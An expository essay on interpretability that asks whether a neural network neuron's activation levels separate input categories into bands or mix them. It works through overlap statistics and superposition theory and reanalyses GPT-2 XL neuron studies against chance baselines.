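# Do a neuron's activation levels correspond to categories? Separate bands versus mixing

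## The question and its terms

Neurons are the individual numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, often try to say what a particular neuron responds to. For many neurons, the best they can do is list the categories that raise its value, such as months of the year, dog breeds and courtroom words. Months might always produce a low value, dog breeds a middling one and courtroom words a high one, so that anyone who sees the value can name the category. Or all three might be mixed together at every level.

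An invented neuron illustrates the difference. Its activation is the value it takes for a given input. The columns below contain the same nine activations and the same words, but the words are paired with different activations in each column.

| Activation | In bands | Interleaved | Pure top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | plaintiff | plaintiff | plaintiff |
| 3.1 | verdict | terrier | verdict |
| 2.9 | appeal | October | terrier |
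| 1.9 | terrier | beagle | October |
| 1.8 | poodle | appeal | January |
| 1.6 | beagle | January | beagle |
| 0.7 | October | June | appeal |
| 0.5 | June | verdict | poodle |
| 0.4 | January | poodle | June |

Suppose someone knows only that a word's activation was 1.8. If the words are in bands, every word near 1.8 is a dog breed, so they would guess "dog breed". If the words are interleaved, the word at 1.8 is a courtroom word and its neighbours are a dog breed and a month, so the activation doesn't help them guess the category. The pure-top column is in between, because every word above 3 is a courtroom word but a word below 3 could be from any category, including another courtroom word at 0.7.

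Some neurons have activation levels that fall into clean bands, each matching a category. *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?* describes a small network that Berkeley and his colleagues trained to judge 576 simple logical arguments. One of its ten hidden units sorted the arguments by their connective. Its mean activation was 0.03 for the 192 arguments with "or", 0.11 for the 192 with "if... then", and 0.82 for the 192 with "not both... and". The bands were narrow enough to leave clear gaps, even between the lower two. This unit is a poor basis for generalising, because the network used an unusual, bell-shaped activation function and Berkeley calls the unit not particularly typical. In another unit of the same network, 456 of the 576 arguments fell into a single band near zero, and the analysis found no input feature common to all of them.

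The open question is whether separate bands are typical or rare among the ordinary neurons of large networks, especially language models.

### Neurons, categories and polysemantic neurons

"Neuron" has two meanings in this literature. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a feed-forward block, also known as a multilayer perceptron or MLP. An MLP neuron is one unit inside that block. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers coming in, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed curve, the activation function:

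a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f turns negative sums into values close to zero and leaves large positive sums almost unchanged. A hidden-state component, by contrast, is one coordinate of the vector that a layer passes to the next. It is not the direct output of f, and its values can be far above or below zero. Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, measured MLP neurons, whereas Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, measured hidden-state components and also called them neurons. A result about one kind may not apply to the other.

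A category is a group of inputs that share a meaning or a label; some papers use the word "concept" instead. Researchers have to choose the categories, which may be the topic labels of a news dataset or clusters that an algorithm finds among words. The choice matters because a neuron whose activation levels mix topics might cleanly separate words by some other property that nobody checked.

The same worry applies to polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated categories. The introductory site AISafety.info describes a neuron in an image network that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If the neuron were responding to sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it too. But when researchers generated many images that strongly activate neurons like this one, they got cats and cars and nothing else sleek. This rules out sleekness, though the categories could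 still share some less obvious property. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

### Two probabilities and three hypotheses

Here, a denotes an activation and c denotes a category. Two questions about them are easy to confuse.

One can collect all the dog breeds and look at how their activations spread out. That is p(a | c), the distribution of activations given the category. Or one can collect every input that lands at some level and ask what share of them are dog breeds. That is P(c | a), the probability of the category given the activation. Bayes' rule connects the two:

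P(c | a) = p(a | c) P(c) / Σₖ p(a | k) P(k)

The sum runs over every category k in the pool of inputs, including a catch-all for unlabeled inputs. P(c) is the proportion of inputs in that pool that belong to category c.

A category can have a narrow band of activations that other categories also fall in. If 100 dog breeds all have activations between 1.5 and 2.0, then P(1.5 < a < 2.0 | dog breed) is 1. But if 800 other words are spread evenly from 0 to 4, 100 of them also fall in that band, so a word with an activation of 1.7 is as likely to be something else as a dog breed. With 8,000 other words, 1,000 fall in the band, and dog breeds make up only 9 per cent of the words there. A histogram of the dog breeds alone is the same in both cases, so it cannot reveal the overlap. For the same reason, an answer that holds for a test set with four labels may fail for ordinary text, where most inputs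 belong to none of the four.

The band hypothesis needs both probabilities to be high. For every category c that the neuron responds to, there has to be an activation band B, meaning a continuous interval of values, such that nearly all the category's inputs land in B and nearly everything that lands in B belongs to the category:

P(a in B | c) ≈ 1 and P(c | a in B) ≈ 1

Haider and colleagues defend a looser version, in which each category has a bell-shaped spread of activations that overlaps only a little with the others.

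Under the mixing hypothesis, P(c | a) stays close to P(c) at most or all levels. If a third of the words are dog breeds, then dog breeds make up roughly a third of the words with activations near 0.5 and roughly a third of those near 3.1. This means p(a | c) is about the same for every category.

The pure-top pattern falls between separate bands and complete mixing. Above some threshold t, nearly all activations come from one category, so P(c | a > t) ≈ 1, while below t the categories mix. This does not determine P(a > t | c), the share of the category's words that activate above t. For example, only three in a hundred courtroom words might exceed the threshold, with the other 97 mixed among words for months and dogs. Pichat and colleagues report a weak tendency toward this pattern.

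This gap has caused problems in research on image networks. A popular way to find an "object detector" was to take the 60 images that activate a unit most and measure the share that show the same kind of object. That share, the precision, estimates P(c | a > t) for a very high t. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared it with the hit rate, P(a > t | c), in the image classifier AlexNet. They had 721,536 images in 1,000 categories, or about 720 per category on average. Even if all of the top 60 images showed lamps, they would make up only a twelfth of an average-sized lamp category. The units that looked most selective had poor hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both. Gale and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, under which all of one category's activations must be higher than every other category's, and found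 no hidden unit that came close to meeting it. The band hypothesis requires even more, since every category would need its own interval with no overlap, and only one of those intervals can be at the top.

### How far apart is apart?

Most real neurons will fit none of these descriptions exactly. Their categories tend towards different activation levels but still overlap across much of the scale, so we need a way to measure the overlap.

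Overlap is the area shared by two categories' activation distributions, ∫ min(p(a | A), p(a | B)) da. It runs from 0 for disjoint distributions to 1 for identical ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random input from one category activates the neuron more than a random input from the other. At 0.5, neither category tends to activate the neuron more, and at 1, every input from the first category activates it more than every input from the second.

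For two bell curves of equal width, both numbers depend only on d, the distance between the means in standard deviations. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, compare these measures in a simulation study for psychologists. With Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the formulas are:

overlap = 2Φ(−d/2) and AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

The two curves cross halfway between their means. Each has a tail of area Φ(−d/2) beyond that point, and the overlap is the sum of the two tails. AUROC is the probability that a random draw from the higher curve exceeds one from the lower. The difference between the two draws has mean d and standard deviation √2, so this probability is Φ(d/√2). The last column of the table gives the share of correct guesses, Φ(d/2), for someone who sees only the activation and must choose between two equally common categories.

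| d | Overlap | AUROC | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.998 | 98% |

Two categories can have an AUROC of 0.92 and still overlap by almost a third, with one guess in six wrong. Separation is harder with more than two categories. When a category has neighbours on both sides, inputs at both ends of its range are mistaken for a neighbour's, so at d = 2 only 68 per cent of guesses for a middle category are correct, compared with 84 per cent when there are only two categories. If ten categories in a row are each 3 standard deviations from the next, the lowest and highest means are 27 standard deviations apart.

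A difference in means is a much weaker finding than separate bands. If two categories have 5,000 inputs each and means a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the difference is five standard errors, which any significance test will detect, but the overlap between the two distributions is 0.96. With enough data, a test of means can find a difference for almost any neuron without providing evidence of separate bands.

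Comparing means can also hide a difference between categories. In one of their simulations, Perugini and colleagues used two bell curves with the same mean, one five times as wide as the other. The AUROC is exactly 0.5, yet the overlap is only 0.35, because most inputs in the wide category produce activation levels that are rare in the narrow one. Checking for separate bands therefore requires looking at the whole distributions.

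Gale and colleagues found the same weakness in a selectivity index based on means. The index divides the difference between a category's mean activation and the mean for all other images by the sum of the two means, so its maximum is 1 when activations are never negative. For example, a unit might take the value 10 for a tenth of lamps and a hundredth of other images, and 0 for the rest. The means are then 1 and 0.1, and the index is 0.82. But 90% of lamps are at 0, as are 99% of other images, and if lamps are one of a thousand equally common categories, only about 1% of the images at 10 are lamps.

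All of these statistics also vary by chance in small samples, so they need a permutation baseline. This involves repeatedly shuffling the category labels at random and recomputing the statistic, which shows what values occur when the labels mean nothing. For two categories of 20 words each, chance alone puts the AUROC below 0.32 or above 0.68 about one time in twenty. A single layer of GPT-2 XL, the language model in the study by Pichat and colleagues, has 6,400 MLP neurons, so a search through the layer would find about 320 outside that range even if none of them really ordered the categories.

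### Why the answer matters

A standard way to explain a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and describe what they share. Under the band hypothesis, this description is correct for the top band but doesn't cover the lower bands, which is easily fixed by collecting examples from each of them too. If the categories mix at every level, the top examples are also mixed, and sampling lower levels won't help. In the pure-top pattern, the top examples have a clear feature in common, so the description seems convincing even though it is wrong about most of what the neuron does.

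The answer also affects how much interpretability researchers need additional tools such as sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that re-expresses a layer's activations as many rarely active features, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. If researchers could divide a neuron's activation range into labelled intervals, they would have much less reason to train one.

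One way to weaken a model's grasp of a category is to set the neurons that respond to it to zero, but this also removes those neurons' responses to everything else. Haider and colleagues instead propose range masking, which sets a neuron to zero only when its activation falls within the band assigned to the target category. They compute that band only from the target category's activations, p(a | c). If categories occupied separate bands, the edit would affect almost nothing besides the target category.

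Range masking can reduce side effects even when categories don't occupy separate bands. In the earlier example, the 100 dog breeds fall between 1.5 and 2.0, while the 800 other words are spread evenly from 0 to 4. Zeroing the whole neuron affects all 800 other words. Masking only the dog-breed range affects 100 of them, a reduction of seven eighths, even though half of the words in that range aren't dog breeds. Almost any edit that touches fewer inputs should reduce side effects, so a reduction can't by itself establish that the categories occupy separate bands.

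## What the arithmetic of a network leads one to expect

Any activation bands would have to be produced by the formula a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), and later parts of the network would have to detect them using the same kind of formula. Working through both steps shows what to expect from a neuron before measuring it. In this section, "neuron" means an MLP neuron unless stated otherwise. The activation function f is ReLU, which turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive sums unchanged.

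### How a neuron reaches its level

Suppose each number coming into a neuron is the strength of a feature, a property of the input that can be present to varying degrees. If only one feature is present and b = 0, the activation is the feature's strength times the neuron's weight for it. A weaker instance of one feature can therefore produce the same activation as a stronger instance of another. For example, an activation of 0.6 could come from a feature with weight 2 at strength 0.3, or from a different feature with weight 1 at strength 0.6.

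Bands would form easily if each feature had a fixed strength when present. Three features that are either absent or at full strength, with weights 1, 2 and 3, would give activations of exactly 1, 2 and 3. If every feature's strength instead ranges from s to 1, a feature with weight w gives activations from ws to w, so two features' ranges stay separate only if one weight is more than 1/s times the other. With strengths between 0.5 and 1, each weight must be more than double the next one down, so the largest weight in a neuron with ten bands must be more than 512 times the smallest. If strengths range down to 0, no choice of positive weights keeps the ranges apart.

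Bands also fail when two features are present at once. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the first two features together produce an activation of 3, the same as the third feature alone.

### Why unrelated features share a neuron

The superposition hypothesis suggests why a neuron might have weights for unrelated features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) treats each feature as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of values across all the neurons in a layer. The layer's activations are the sum of these patterns, each multiplied by its feature's strength. A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Using those extra directions causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others. If features are rarely present, they rarely interfere, and the benefit of representing more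 of them can outweigh the interference.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the networks represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the networks represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

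Neurons can also respond to several features for other reasons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives the example of two features that each have their own hidden-state component. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees makes both components respond to both features, even though there are still only two features and no information is lost. The survey also describes work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that random starting weights can place several features on one neuron even in a layer with enough neurons for all of them. Whichever explanation is right, the next example only requires a neuron to have sizeable weights for two features.

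### Two features in one neuron

Features A and B appear equally often and never together, and the strength of each varies evenly from 0 to 1. The neuron has weight 2 for A and weight 1 for B:

a = ReLU(2x_A + x_B)

Suppose 100 inputs with A have activations spread evenly from 0 to 2, and 100 inputs with B have activations spread evenly from 0 to 1. All 50 inputs above 1 are then A inputs. Below 1 there are 50 A inputs and 100 B inputs, so a third are A, and that share is the same near 0.1 as near 0.9.

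This is the pure-top pattern, and unequal weights are enough to produce it. The activations for A and B have an overlap of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.75. Someone who guesses A for activations above 1 and B for those below 1 will be right three times in four.

The sharp edge at 1 comes from assuming that strengths are evenly spread. If instances become rarer as strength increases, the change is gradual. With exponentially distributed strengths averaging 1, A's share rises from a third at levels near 0 to 58 per cent at level 2 and 91 per cent at level 6.

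Adding a third feature makes the pattern easier to mistake for bands. If A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and their strengths are again evenly spread, the inputs at each level divide as follows.

| Activation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 to 2 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 0 to 1 | 18% | 27% | 55% |

Each feature is the most common one in its own third of the range, and the mean activations are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. But two thirds of A's inputs are outside A's third, and nearly half of the inputs in the lowest third aren't C. A study that reported only the means, or only the most common category at each level, would miss this overlap and would seem to have found three bands.

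A negative constant b can turn a mixed neuron into one that responds to a single feature, because it removes activations from the bottom of the range, where the mixing is. With b = −1, for example, the two-feature neuron stays at 0 for every B input and activates only for A inputs above half strength.

Elhage and colleagues found similar weights in a trained network. They trained 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, and many of the neurons developed a large weight for one "primary" feature and smaller weights for others. They concluded that such a neuron's highest activations would come almost entirely from its primary feature, while its lower activations would be much more mixed. They noted that researchers had described language-model neurons similarly, but called the resemblance only suggestive. Their synthetic features also had evenly spread strengths, as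 in the example above, and real features may not.

### What the next layer can read

Even if a neuron's categories occupied separate bands, later layers would need a way to distinguish the bands. In a transformer, an MLP neuron's activation a multiplies a fixed vector, and the block adds the result to the hidden state. Later units take weighted sums of the hidden state. Leaving aside normalisation, the neuron therefore contributes v × a to a later unit's sum, where v is a constant.

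If the weight v is positive, a higher activation always pushes the later unit up, and if v is negative, a higher activation pushes it down. A single ReLU unit can therefore respond only to levels above 1, or only to levels below 1, but no choice of weight and constant makes it respond only to levels between 1 and 3. Elhage and colleagues argue from this that networks will mostly represent features as directions, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, but not a nonlinear code.

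Several units together can detect a band:

g(a) = ReLU(a − 1) − 2 ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(a − 3)

| a | ReLU(a − 1) | −2 ReLU(a − 2) | ReLU(a − 3) | g(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | −4 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit makes g start rising at 1, the second turns the rise into a fall at 2, and the third stops the fall at 3. Reading one band of one neuron therefore takes three units. If the unit that receives the sum has its own ReLU, the first two are enough, because that ReLU sets the negative values above 3 to zero. Neighbouring bands can share units, but ten bands in a row still take twelve units with this method. A network that packed ten categories into one neuron would then need twelve more neurons to separate them, while ten neurons would be enough to give each category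 its own.

Normalisation also makes bands harder to use, because before each block a transformer divides the hidden state by a measure of its overall size, which depends on everything else in the input. A contribution of 1.8 remains 1.8 when the size is 1 but becomes 1.2 when the size is 1.5. If the boundary between two bands were at 1.5, the same activation would fall into different bands for later units, depending on the sentence. Dividing everything by the same number preserves the ratios between components, so normalisation disrupts a code based on which neurons are active less than one based on exact levels. Wide bands might also remain usable if the overall size varies little.

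### How other neurons resolve the ambiguity

Later units read many neurons at once, so a category can be ambiguous in one neuron and still be clear from the layer as a whole. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate superposition by representing three colours with two numbers, which here play the part of hidden-state components:

| Colour at full strength | First number | Second number |
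|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Green and blue have the same first number whenever they have the same strength. If their strengths vary in the same way, the two can't be told apart by the first number at any level, so the mixing is complete. The second number is positive for green and negative for blue, so its sign is enough to tell them apart.

This works only while few features are present together. A dark red (red at one third, no green or blue) and a salmon (red at 1, green and blue both at two thirds) give the same pair, (1/3, 0). If at most two of red, green and blue can be present, the salmon can't occur and each pair of numbers identifies a single colour. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also proved that, for features that are either on or off, a ReLU with a suitable negative constant can recover exactly which ones are active. It does so by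 applying a threshold to each feature's combined signal, so it doesn't have to detect a band. With well-spread directions, the number of active features can grow roughly with the square root of the number of neurons.

Shi and colleagues describe a trained network that also relies on combinations of neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained its 50 hidden neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 features. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the experimenters moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested, so the choice of neurons determined which feature the network treated as present. This sharing appeared when the training objective penalised large errors more heavily than ordinary squared error does. Under ordinary squared error, the network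 computed half the features and dropped the rest.

A rough calculation shows why sharing neurons does so little harm. If each feature used six of the 50 neurons, chosen at random, two features would have 0.72 neurons in common on average. When only one of the two is active, the average activation across the other feature's six neurons is about 12 per cent of what it would be if that feature were present, which a threshold can usually filter out.

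Elhage and colleagues found a case where one neuron corrects for another. The first neuron has a weight of 2 for one feature and −½ for a second, and the features can take negative values. An activation of 0.5 could mean that the first feature is at 0.25 or that the second is at −1. The neuron's output weights are ½ for the first feature's output and 2 for the second's. When the first feature is at 1, the activation is 2, so the first output correctly receives 1 but the second receives 4 when it should be 0. Another neuron strongly inhibits the second output in this situation, pushing it below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to 0. The network's answer is therefore close to correct, even though the first neuron remains ambiguous.

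### Decodable information and used information

An observer with labelled inputs can record which categories appear at each activation level and use that record to guess the category of a new input. In the two-feature example, the guess is right three times in four. This shows that the level carries information about the category, but not that any later unit uses the level to identify the category.

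Shi and colleagues separate these claims when they grade evidence about features. The weakest claim is that some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess made without the activations. A much stronger claim is that changing the feature inside the network changes the network's behaviour by the proposed route. They also describe a proof by Hänni and colleagues that certain random, untrained networks contain decodable information about whether both inputs in any given pair are active. Since these networks are untrained, training can't have given them a use for that information.

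The two accounts predict different results when someone changes only a neuron's activation. If later units distinguish the bands, moving the activation from the dog-breed band to the courtroom band should make the network behave as though the word were a courtroom word. If later units only multiply the activation by a weight, raising it should strengthen whatever the neuron already promotes. Range masking doesn't test this difference, because setting the neuron to zero removes its contribution whether or not later units distinguish the bands.

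### How a network could still read bands

Later layers are nonlinear, so in principle they can read bands, and Elhage and colleagues give an example of a code that would need them to. It packs two numbers x and y, each from 0 up to 1, into a single number t:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

Here Z is the number of bands, and ⌊Zx⌋ means Zx rounded down to a whole number. With Z = 3, x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, t is (1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4. This is in the middle third of the range, so x is between one third and two thirds, and the position of t within that third gives y exactly. A network can't compute the sudden jumps in this formula, but it can approximate them with steep slopes. Even with only three bands and fairly wide slopes, the code reconstructed evenly spread values of x and y more accurately than storing only one of them or their average did. But Elhage and colleagues built this code by hand, and they doubt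 that trained networks use such schemes widely.

The number of neurons needed to read bands also depends on the architecture. Many newer language models, including Llama, use gated units, which pass one weighted sum through an activation function and multiply the result by a second weighted sum. With ReLU, a single gated unit can compute ReLU(a − 1) × (3 − a), which rises to 1 at a = 2, returns to 0 at a = 3 and is negative beyond that. A ReLU in a later unit can remove the negative part. Saving space may also matter more in the hidden state than in the MLP. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 MLP neurons per layer but only 1,600 hidden-state components, so using several MLP neurons to read a crowded component could be worthwhile. Some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, store items at different magnitudes.

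Berkeley's logic network had two advantages over ordinary language models. Its bell-shaped units rise and then fall as their input grows, so a single unit can respond most strongly to a middle range of input. The connectives it sorted also didn't vary in strength, since each was either present in an argument or absent. For an ordinary MLP neuron whose features vary in strength, we should by default expect mixing when the weights are similar and the pure-top pattern when one weight is much larger than the others.

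## GPT-2 XL: word categories mixed within a neuron's strongest responses

Pichat and colleagues found that the words that most activate an MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL come from heavily mixed categories, though the very strongest words tend slightly to resemble one another. Some of their statistics would be about the same if the categories were random, and others exaggerate the differences between categories. They report no permutation baseline, but elementary probability gives rough chance values for most of what they measured.

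### A hundred tokens per neuron

GPT-2 XL reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) uses activations from researchers at OpenAI, who ran the model on a large set of 64-token passages from the web and recorded every neuron's value at every token. For each neuron in layers 0 and 1, the first two of the model's 48 layers, Pichat and colleagues took the 100 tokens with the highest mean activation. A token that occurs in many passages therefore has only one activation per neuron in this study, its average.

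The group's first paper on the subject, *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024), includes an example from layer 1, neuron 113. These are some of its tokens that have the same activation, or very nearly:

| Mean activation | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 2.62 | Finland, Sard |
| 2.25 | Denmark, vanilla, Switzerland |
| 2.15 | whiskey, Tobacco |
| 2.00 | tobacco, Croatia |
| 1.81 | Presbyter, Vanilla, sweetness |
| 1.70 | Hungary, isky |
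| 1.66 | alcohol, sweets |
| 1.55 | Rye, cocoa |

Most of these tokens are either European places or things that people drink, smoke or taste. The two kinds alternate from 1.70 to 2.25, so an activation of 2.25 could belong to a country or a flavouring. The two tokens at 2.62 both look like places, if "Sard" is the beginning of "Sardinia", but two tokens are too few to show that the strongest activations belong only to places.

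To get categories for thousands of neurons, Pichat and colleagues divided each neuron's 100 tokens into five clusters, using two methods. The first grouped tokens with similar embeddings, the vectors that GPT-2 XL looks up for tokens before its first layer. For the second, they prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to group the tokens. They kept only neurons whose clusters all had at least six tokens, which left about a third of the neurons in each layer.

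### Differences between cluster averages

Pichat and colleagues named each neuron's clusters K1 to K5, from lowest mean activation to highest. They then applied the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all tokens by activation and checks whether the clusters' average ranks differ more than expected by chance.

| Layer and clustering method | Neurons | Significant at the 5% level | Average gap from K1 to K5, in standard deviations |
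|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, embeddings | 2,194 | 21% | 0.82 |
| Layer 0, GPT-4o | 2,316 | 18% | 0.90 |
| Layer 1, embeddings | 2,192 | 31% | 1.00 |
| Layer 1, GPT-4o | 1,942 | 30% | 1.09 |

These gaps are far too small for the clusters to form separate bands. If the clusters had bell-shaped distributions, the two whose means are furthest apart would have an overlap of 0.68 at a gap of 0.82 standard deviations, and 0.58 at a gap of 1.09. Neighbouring clusters differ by only 0.17 to 0.35 standard deviations on average, which would mean an overlap of 0.86 or more.

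Even so, the gaps are larger than the real differences between categories, because sorting the clusters by their means guarantees that K5 comes out above K1. If the clusters were random sets of 20 tokens, their means would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation 1/√20, or 0.224, times that of the tokens. The highest of five such means is on average 2.33 of these smaller standard deviations above the lowest, so the average gap from K1 to K5 would be 2.33 × 0.224 = 0.52 of the tokens' standard deviation. More than half of the gap in layer 0 could arise this way.

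Sorting also affects the spacing. With random clusters, the gaps at the two ends (K1 to K2 and K4 to K5) average 0.15 standard deviations, and the two middle gaps average 0.11. The gaps between the embedding clusters in layer 0 are also wider at the ends (0.24, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.28).

Pichat and colleagues infer from the larger top gap that clusters with high means stand apart while those with low means don't. In units of activation, the top gap is 1.6 to 2 times the bottom gap. Random clusters would also produce some asymmetry, because a neuron's activations usually have a long upper tail, and a few very high values can pull one cluster's mean well above the rest. If the tail falls off exponentially, random clusters would have a top gap about a third larger than the bottom one. The observed asymmetry is greater, so it may be evidence of the pure-top pattern, but a heavier tail could also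 explain it.

The chance value of 0.52 is probably too low, since it assumes five equal clusters and small clusters have more variable means. With clusters of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 tokens, the chance gap rises to 0.56. GPT-4o also failed to place some tokens in any cluster. If it had placed only 60, in clusters of 12, the chance gap would be 0.67. The GPT-4o clusters do seem to have been smaller or less equal in size than the embedding clusters, since in both layers they have larger gaps but reach significance in fewer neurons.

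Chance explains only part of the gap. The variances from chance and from real differences add together, so removing a chance gap of 0.56 leaves a real gap of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations. Even the two most distant clusters would then overlap by about two thirds to three quarters.

The Kruskal-Wallis results are better evidence of a real relation, because the test does not depend on the order of the clusters. With random clusters, about 5 per cent of neurons should give a significant result, and Pichat and colleagues found 18 to 31 per cent. At face value, cluster and activation are related in at least a minority of neurons. The true share could be higher, since a test on 100 tokens will miss many weak relations.

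But the test assumes that the 100 tokens are independent, and many vocabularies contain the same word in several spellings. In neuron 113, "rye" has an activation of 1.44 and "Rye" 1.55, while "tobacco" has 2.00 and "Tobacco" 2.15. Any sensible clustering will put such spellings together. In the extreme case where the 100 tokens formed 50 pairs with identical activations, they would carry only as much information as 50 tokens. The test statistic would be about twice as large as it should be, and nearly a third of neurons would pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance.

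Real twins match less exactly than that and many tokens have none, so the true inflation must be smaller, but it could still account for a good part of the excess over 5 per cent. Similar activations for "rye" and "Rye" do link activation to meaning, but they don't show that drinks as a category have their own activation level. A permutation baseline would therefore have to keep all spellings of a word together when shuffling the labels.

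### How much of the range each cluster covers

Pichat and colleagues also measured how much the clusters' activation ranges overlap. For each GPT-4o cluster, they took the interval from its lowest activation to its highest, counted how many of the neuron's tokens from any cluster fell inside, and divided that count by the number of tokens in the cluster. The ratio is 1 when no other cluster's tokens fall in the interval.

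The average ratios were between 4.9 and 5.1 in layer 0 and between 4.5 and 4.7 in layer 1, so the range of a typical cluster contains four or five times as many tokens as the cluster itself. Pichat and colleagues describe this as strong interleaving.

It is also almost exactly what random clusters would give. If all 100 tokens are ordered by activation and 20 of them belong to one random cluster, those 20 divide the ordering into 21 stretches, 19 between cluster members and one beyond each end. The other 80 tokens are equally likely to land in any stretch, so on average 80 × 19/21, or about 72, fall between the cluster's lowest and highest members. Adding the 20 members gives a span of about 92 tokens and a ratio of 4.6.

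As with the gaps, unequal clusters raise the chance value:

| Tokens in a random cluster | Average span, out of 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84 | 8.4 |
| 15 | 89 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 92 | 4.6 |
| 25 | 94 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 95 | 3.2 |

A neuron with one cluster of each size would have an average ratio of 5.2. Without the actual cluster sizes, we can't tell whether ratios of 4.5 to 5.1 are at chance or somewhat below it.

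The results are therefore what complete mixing predicts, but considerable separation would hardly change them, because the span depends only on a cluster's two most extreme tokens. If 19 of a neuron's 20 courtroom words took the top 19 places and the last one came 92nd, the courtroom range would contain 92 tokens. Its ratio would be 4.6, the same as for a random cluster, even though the neuron would have an almost perfectly pure top.

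Less extreme cases give a similar result. With five bell-shaped clusters of 20 tokens, evenly spaced, the average ratio falls only slowly as they move apart:

| True distance from the lowest to the highest cluster mean | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 |
| 1 standard deviation | 4.4 |
| 2 standard deviations | 4.0 |
| 4 standard deviations | 2.9 |

The cluster means suggest real differences of 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, but differences of that size would lower the ratio by less than 0.2, which is smaller than the uncertainty from the cluster sizes alone. Measures that use every token, such as overlap or AUROC, would not have this problem.

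Pichat and colleagues report that interleaving was statistically significant for nearly every cluster. They used a chi-square test, which measures how far counts depart from expected values, and set the expected count to the size of the cluster itself, so the test compares the data with no overlap at all. For a cluster of 20 tokens among 100, a span of 28 or more is significant, while random mixing gives a span of 92. The test can reject clean bands, but it can't show whether a neuron is closer to moderate separation or to complete mixing.

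The chi-square test is still useful as evidence against clean bands because, unlike an average ratio, it applies to individual neurons. If one neuron in ten had perfect bands and the rest were fully mixed, the average ratio would be 4.3, and the banded neurons might go unnoticed. The chi-square results rule out that many. K5, the cluster with the highest mean, escaped rejection most often, but in only 3 of 2,316 neurons in layer 0 and 7 of 1,942 in layer 1. Strict bands are practically absent with these clusters and tokens.

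### Whether tokens at similar levels are alike

Pichat and colleagues also worked in the other direction, testing whether tokens with similar activation levels have related meanings. They divided each neuron's 100 tokens into four groups of 25 by activation and calculated the average cosine similarity between the embeddings in each group. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. This analysis used all 6,400 neurons in each layer.

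| Activation group | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 25 tokens | 0.3933 | 0.4261 |
| Second highest | 0.3644 | 0.3956 |
| Second lowest | 0.3538 | 0.3829 |
| Lowest 25 tokens | 0.3485 | 0.3753 |

Pichat and colleagues tested whether the groups were homogeneous by comparing each group's average similarity with the third quartile for all pairs of the neuron's 100 tokens, the similarity that only a quarter of pairs exceed. The average fell below this threshold in at least 97 per cent of groups in layer 0 and at least 96 per cent in layer 1. They concluded that tokens with similar activations have little in common.

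Random groups of tokens would do just as badly. To pass, a group of 25 tokens needs an average similarity, taken over its 300 pairs, above the third quartile for all pairs. In a random group, this average will be close to the average over all pairs, so it will nearly always be below the third quartile, just as the mean height of a random group of adults is nearly always below the height that only a quarter of adults exceed. Perfect bands could pass, but a group with a moderate excess of one category would usually fail, like a random group.

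*Neuropsychology of AI* makes the same comparison for neighbouring tokens whose activations agree to two decimal places. Their average similarity was below the third quartile in every neuron in both layers, which is again what chance would produce.

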